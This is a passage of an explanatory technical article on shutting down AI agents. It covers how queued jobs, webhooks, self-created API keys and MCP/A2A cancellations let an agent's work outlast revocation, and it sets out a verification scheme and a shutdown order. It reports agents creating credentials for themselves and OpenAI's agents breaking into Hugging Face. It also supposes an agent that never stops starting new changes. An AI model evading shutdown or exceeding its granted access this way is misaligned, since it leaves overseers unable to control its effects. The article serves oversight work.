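| Every gateway refused, but the stores' records are missing or the period isn't over | Undetermined |
| A gateway allowed a call after the deadline, or a late change appeared | Failed, even if the gateway refuses later calls |

The drill is worth repeating with one receiver cut off from its gateways, as in the experiment, to find out whether the missing confirmations set off an alarm. This time those gateways will probably accept calls. Afterwards, the administrator should delete the test agents as well as their tokens, because South warns that a revoked agent may keep its registration and trust relationships, which somebody could use later.

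If a late change appears even though every gateway refused the agent in time, the most likely cause is a job that another service accepted before the revocation.

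## What continues after an agent's credentials are revoked

Work that an agent has already started can continue even if every gateway rejects the agent's token. Other services accepted that work while the token was valid, and many of them never check the token again.

Suppose that Ana's assistant was organising a two-day company meeting when the administrator revoked its access at 9:10, and that all its gateways now refuse it. Any of these things could still happen:

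| What remains | Example | What gets checked later |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | A mail service has accepted 40 invitations and will send them at 11:00 | Often nothing, because the service checked the token when it accepted the batch |
| Scheduled task | A script copies the guest list to a spreadsheet every night | The script's own account, which still works |
| Webhook, a call one service makes to another when something happens | A survey site reports each guest's reply to an automation service, which orders a meal | Whether the call really came from the survey site |
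| Reservation | A hotel is holding 40 rooms and confirms them automatically at 18:00 | Nothing |
| Open connection | The assistant still receives calendar changes over a connection it opened at 8:30 | Nothing, if the service checks tokens only when a client connects |
| Another credential | The assistant uses an API key that it created for itself last week | The key, which is valid |
| Copied data | Someone uses the guests' phone numbers, which the assistant has already copied | Nothing |

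Every call checks the API key, but the key passes because nobody has revoked it. The script and the webhook also pass their checks, which don't depend on Ana's grant. Nobody can add a check to the copied phone numbers.

The mail service could recheck Ana's permission just before sending, but it would have to store the ID of her grant with the batch and check it with the issuer. Storing the access token instead wouldn't work, because a one-hour token would have expired by 11:00. Some jobs, such as a monthly payroll run, should outlast the person who set them up. These need their own accounts, which the administrator has to remember when shutting down an agent that uses them.

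A queue can prolong an agent's effects for much longer than the revocation delay. If an agent adds *v* jobs a second for *t* seconds, and the service completes only *w* jobs a second, the remaining jobs take

(*v* − *w*)*t*/*w* seconds

to finish. An agent that adds 10 jobs a second for ten minutes to a queue that handles two a second leaves 4,800 jobs, which take another 40 minutes. Reducing the revocation delay from 30 seconds to two would shorten that by less than two minutes.

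### A booking that survives cancellation, revocation and exit

Zhu and Wang, in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which the operator appears to have stopped everything. It would go like this if Ana's assistant used a booking agent at another company, and Ben's assistant used the same one:

1. The assistant reserves 40 hotel rooms and sends the booking company a message to confirm them. The message goes into a queue.
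2. The administrator cancels the assistant's task and receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded.
3. The administrator revokes the assistant's token.
4. The assistant's process exits.
5. The booking agent takes the message from the queue and confirms the rooms, and the employer has to pay for them.

The administrator has accurate evidence that the cancellation, the revocation and the exit all succeeded, and no gateway missed an update. But none of those three steps removed the message. The booking agent confirms the rooms with its own access to the hotel, so it doesn't need the assistant's token.

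Shutting down the booking agent would prevent step 5, but it would also stop Ben's bookings.

### Blocking the work as well as the token

Zhu and Wang start with a cut-off in the issuer's records. Each permission has a version number. If Ana's permission is version 4, the cut-off retires that version, and the issuer will no longer create, delegate or extend access under it. Because the cut-off uses a number instead of a time, the services' clocks don't have to agree. But the message in the queue already carries version 4, so the cut-off alone doesn't stop the booking.

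Every service that can cause an effect therefore has to install its own block against version 4 and check for it at the last point where it can still refuse. Say the issuer records the cut-off at 9:10:00 and the hotel installs its block at 9:10:05. If the hotel accepts a confirmation at 9:10:03, the booking stands and the hotel issues a signed receipt for it. If the confirmation arrives at 9:10:06, the hotel refuses it, even though the assistant sent the original message at 8:50. The hotel's own log shows whether the block or the confirmation came first.

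The administrator also needs to know about messages in transit. The booking company might report that it has nothing left to send, then send a booking a moment later. The hotel might report an empty inbox just before that booking arrives. Both reports are true when they are made, but neither includes the booking.

To prevent this, Zhu and Wang give each message between services a unique ID, and the issuer freezes the list of outstanding IDs at the cut-off. Each message on the list must then be accepted by a known service, refused by a block, or expire. Comparing the number sent with the number received isn't enough, because a lost message and a duplicate would cancel each other out.

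If the booking agent switches the job to Ben's permission, the system has to record the switch before the hotel accepts the booking. The switch can't add rooms or otherwise enlarge the job.

The evidence leads to one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has installed its block, and all the old work and messages are accounted for |
| Not quiescent | Something specific can still cause an effect, such as an open job, or a service accepted old work after its block |
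| Indeterminate | Nobody has found such a problem, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory |

Neither of the other verdicts changes to "quiescent" just because time has passed. A service that hasn't replied after an hour is still indeterminate, because its work may still be running.

A verdict of "quiescent" means only that Ana's old permission can't cause new effects at the listed services. Ben's work may continue, and bookings made before the block remain. The verdict doesn't cover any service left off the list.

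### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the system. In seven of the 17 cases, one program tried to record a harmless "effect" after an intervention:

| What the test did | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | 2 of 2 |
| Also retired the permission at the issuer, but installed no block | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the permission and installed a block | 0 of 2 |
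| Restarted the system after installing the block | 0 of 1 |
| Installed the block while another program still held old records | 0 of 1 |

In the first three rows, the worker scheduled the effect before the test intervened, and acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the effect. Since the timing was the same, the block is the likely reason for the different results.

The other 10 cases covered the verdicts and record-keeping. For example, two cases with missing evidence came out as indeterminate, and an open job and a message in transit each came out as not quiescent. All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker agreed with these results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

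The test shows that the program follows its rules, but not that real services would. It made no network requests, and its MCP and A2A services were only labels. It didn't measure token revocation or process exit as separate ways to stop an agent. The hotel example therefore rests on reasoning, which shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

Some services reveal too little for an administrator to tell whether work has stopped. If the hotel can't list its outstanding work, block it, or prove that it ended or expired, the best available verdict is indeterminate, because the administrator would see the same thing whether the hotel had dropped the booking or was about to confirm it. An enforced expiry would help in a way that more outside monitoring wouldn't. If the hotel releases unconfirmed rooms after 24 hours and nobody can extend the reservation, the administrator can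 wait until then.

Most companies probably can't produce all this evidence today, but it is still useful to ask a supplier whether it can list an agent's outstanding jobs and refuse them when they are about to take effect.

### Cancelling a task is only a request

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to use tools. Its Tasks extension is for calls that take too long to answer immediately. The server returns a task ID, which the client uses to ask for the result later or to cancel the task:

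```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tasks/cancel",
  "params": { "taskId": "hotel-booking-40" }
}
```

The server replies:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": { "resultType": "complete" }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but not to stop the work. The word "complete" in the server's reply describes the reply, so the task may still be running. Its status may stay at "working" for a while and later change to "completed".

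The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the request. This is convenient for developers but can hinder an investigation, because the client needs the task ID to find out how the task ended. The July 2026 revision of MCP also removed the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. An administrator should therefore save the task IDs before shutting down the agent.

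Whether the work stops depends on the tool's code. When the client cancels, Model Context Protocol's C# library passes that code a signal, but code that ignores the signal can keep running. A task's time limit only controls when the server may discard the task's record, so the work could continue after the record is gone.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a standard for passing work from one agent to another. An agent that receives a cancellation tries to stop the task, but it may be too late, or the task may be at a stage where the agent can't cancel it. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that trying to cancel a finished task returns "TaskNotCancelableError". An administrator who gets this error should check what the task did before it finished.

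Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* advises clients to expect no further updates after cancelling a task, if the other agent supports cancellation. A lack of updates therefore isn't evidence that every job behind the task has stopped. The client can't check those jobs itself because A2A is designed to hide the other agent's tools and plans. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a cancelled A2A task would remain indeterminate unless the other company supplied more evidence.

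An A2A agent can also report progress through a webhook, and Ghumare advises planning for duplicate messages. A late "completed" message could start the next step of a plan that the administrator has cancelled. A2A requires the receiver to check that it created the task. The receiver should also check that nobody has since cancelled it.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found in tests of widely used agent frameworks that work can finish after a cancellation or timeout.

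### A shutdown order

An administrator can deal with most of the leftovers by shutting the agent down in this order:

1. **Refuse new calls.** Block the agent at every gateway and at any service it can reach directly. Otherwise it can add jobs as fast as someone removes them.
2. **Revoke grants and other credentials.** Include refresh tokens, API keys, sessions and sub-agents' tokens. The services' logs may show credentials that the agent created for itself.
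3. **Drain queues and schedules.** Hold or delete the agent's jobs instead of letting them run. Turn off schedules, automatic retries and webhooks first, because they can create more jobs. Then cancel reservations.
4. **Close connections.** The agent can't reopen them with credentials that no longer work.
5. **Stop the process.** Also disable any program that restarts it automatically.
6. **Reconcile effects.** Compare the calls in the gateways' logs with the records at the mail service, the hotel and everywhere else the agent worked. Mark each effect as done, not done or unknown.

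Stopping the process comes late because its memory may hold the only copy of some task IDs. That order is reasonable only if the first two steps contain the agent. If the agent can run commands on a server or reach services that the administrator can't block, stopping it at once is safer. Pausing the process may be a good compromise, because the agent then can't act but its memory remains available.

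Revoking an agent's credential can make it harder to cancel work the agent has already started. Suppose an employer's AI assistant has made reservations, and the booking company accepts cancellations only from the assistant's credential. Once that credential is revoked, the employer's administrator can't cancel the reservations either. The employer should set up a separate cleanup credential in advance that can list and cancel work but not create any, and the agent must not have access to it.

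OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face then revoked and replaced the compromised credentials, rebuilt the affected systems and began replacing other secrets, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI got in touch to ask that the credentials be revoked, it learned that they already had been.

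### Stopping halfway through a change

A prompt shutdown can leave a change half finished. Suppose the assistant is moving a meeting to a different room, which takes four calls. The result of stopping it depends on the order of the calls:

| Calls completed | Release old room, book new room, change calendar, email guests | Book new room, change calendar, email guests, release old room |
|---|---|---|
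| 1 | The meeting has no room | The meeting has two rooms, and the calendar shows the old one |
| 2 | The calendar shows a room that somebody else can now book | The calendar shows the new room, but the guests have no email about it |
| 3 | The calendar is right, but the guests have no email about it | Everyone has the right room, and the old one is still booked |

The second order is better because the calendar always shows a room that the meeting still has. At worst, there is an extra booking and some guests go to the old room. Developers can build this kind of order into agents' tools, putting the step that is hardest to undo as late as possible.

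Zhu and Wang leave effects from before the block in place and treat repairs as separate work that needs its own permission. This is sensible, since restoring a misbehaving agent's access to let it clean up would defeat the purpose of revoking it. A person or a small recovery program can do the repairs instead, using a plan that the gateway saved before the first call. If only the agent has a copy of the plan, that copy may be missing or wrong.

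The hardest calls to repair are those with an unknown result. For example, the gateway might send a payment to the hotel's bank and lose the connection before the bank replies. Sending the payment again could pay the hotel twice, but assuming it failed could leave the bill unpaid. If each payment has its own reference, the recovery program can use it to check the payment's status with the bank. If the bank has no result yet, the program should wait.

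Undoing a completed step may also cost money, for example if the hotel charges for cancelling 40 rooms. Sometimes it is cheaper to finish the change, provided someone other than the revoked agent checks it and carries it out.

The administrator may reasonably let the agent finish its current change before revoking its access if Ana has simply left and the assistant was working properly. The gateway could allow only the remaining calls for that change, for at most a minute. If the agent decided for itself when it had finished, it could keep starting new changes and never stop. An agent that is already causing harm should be cut off immediately, even if that leaves a meeting without a room and someone has to find one.
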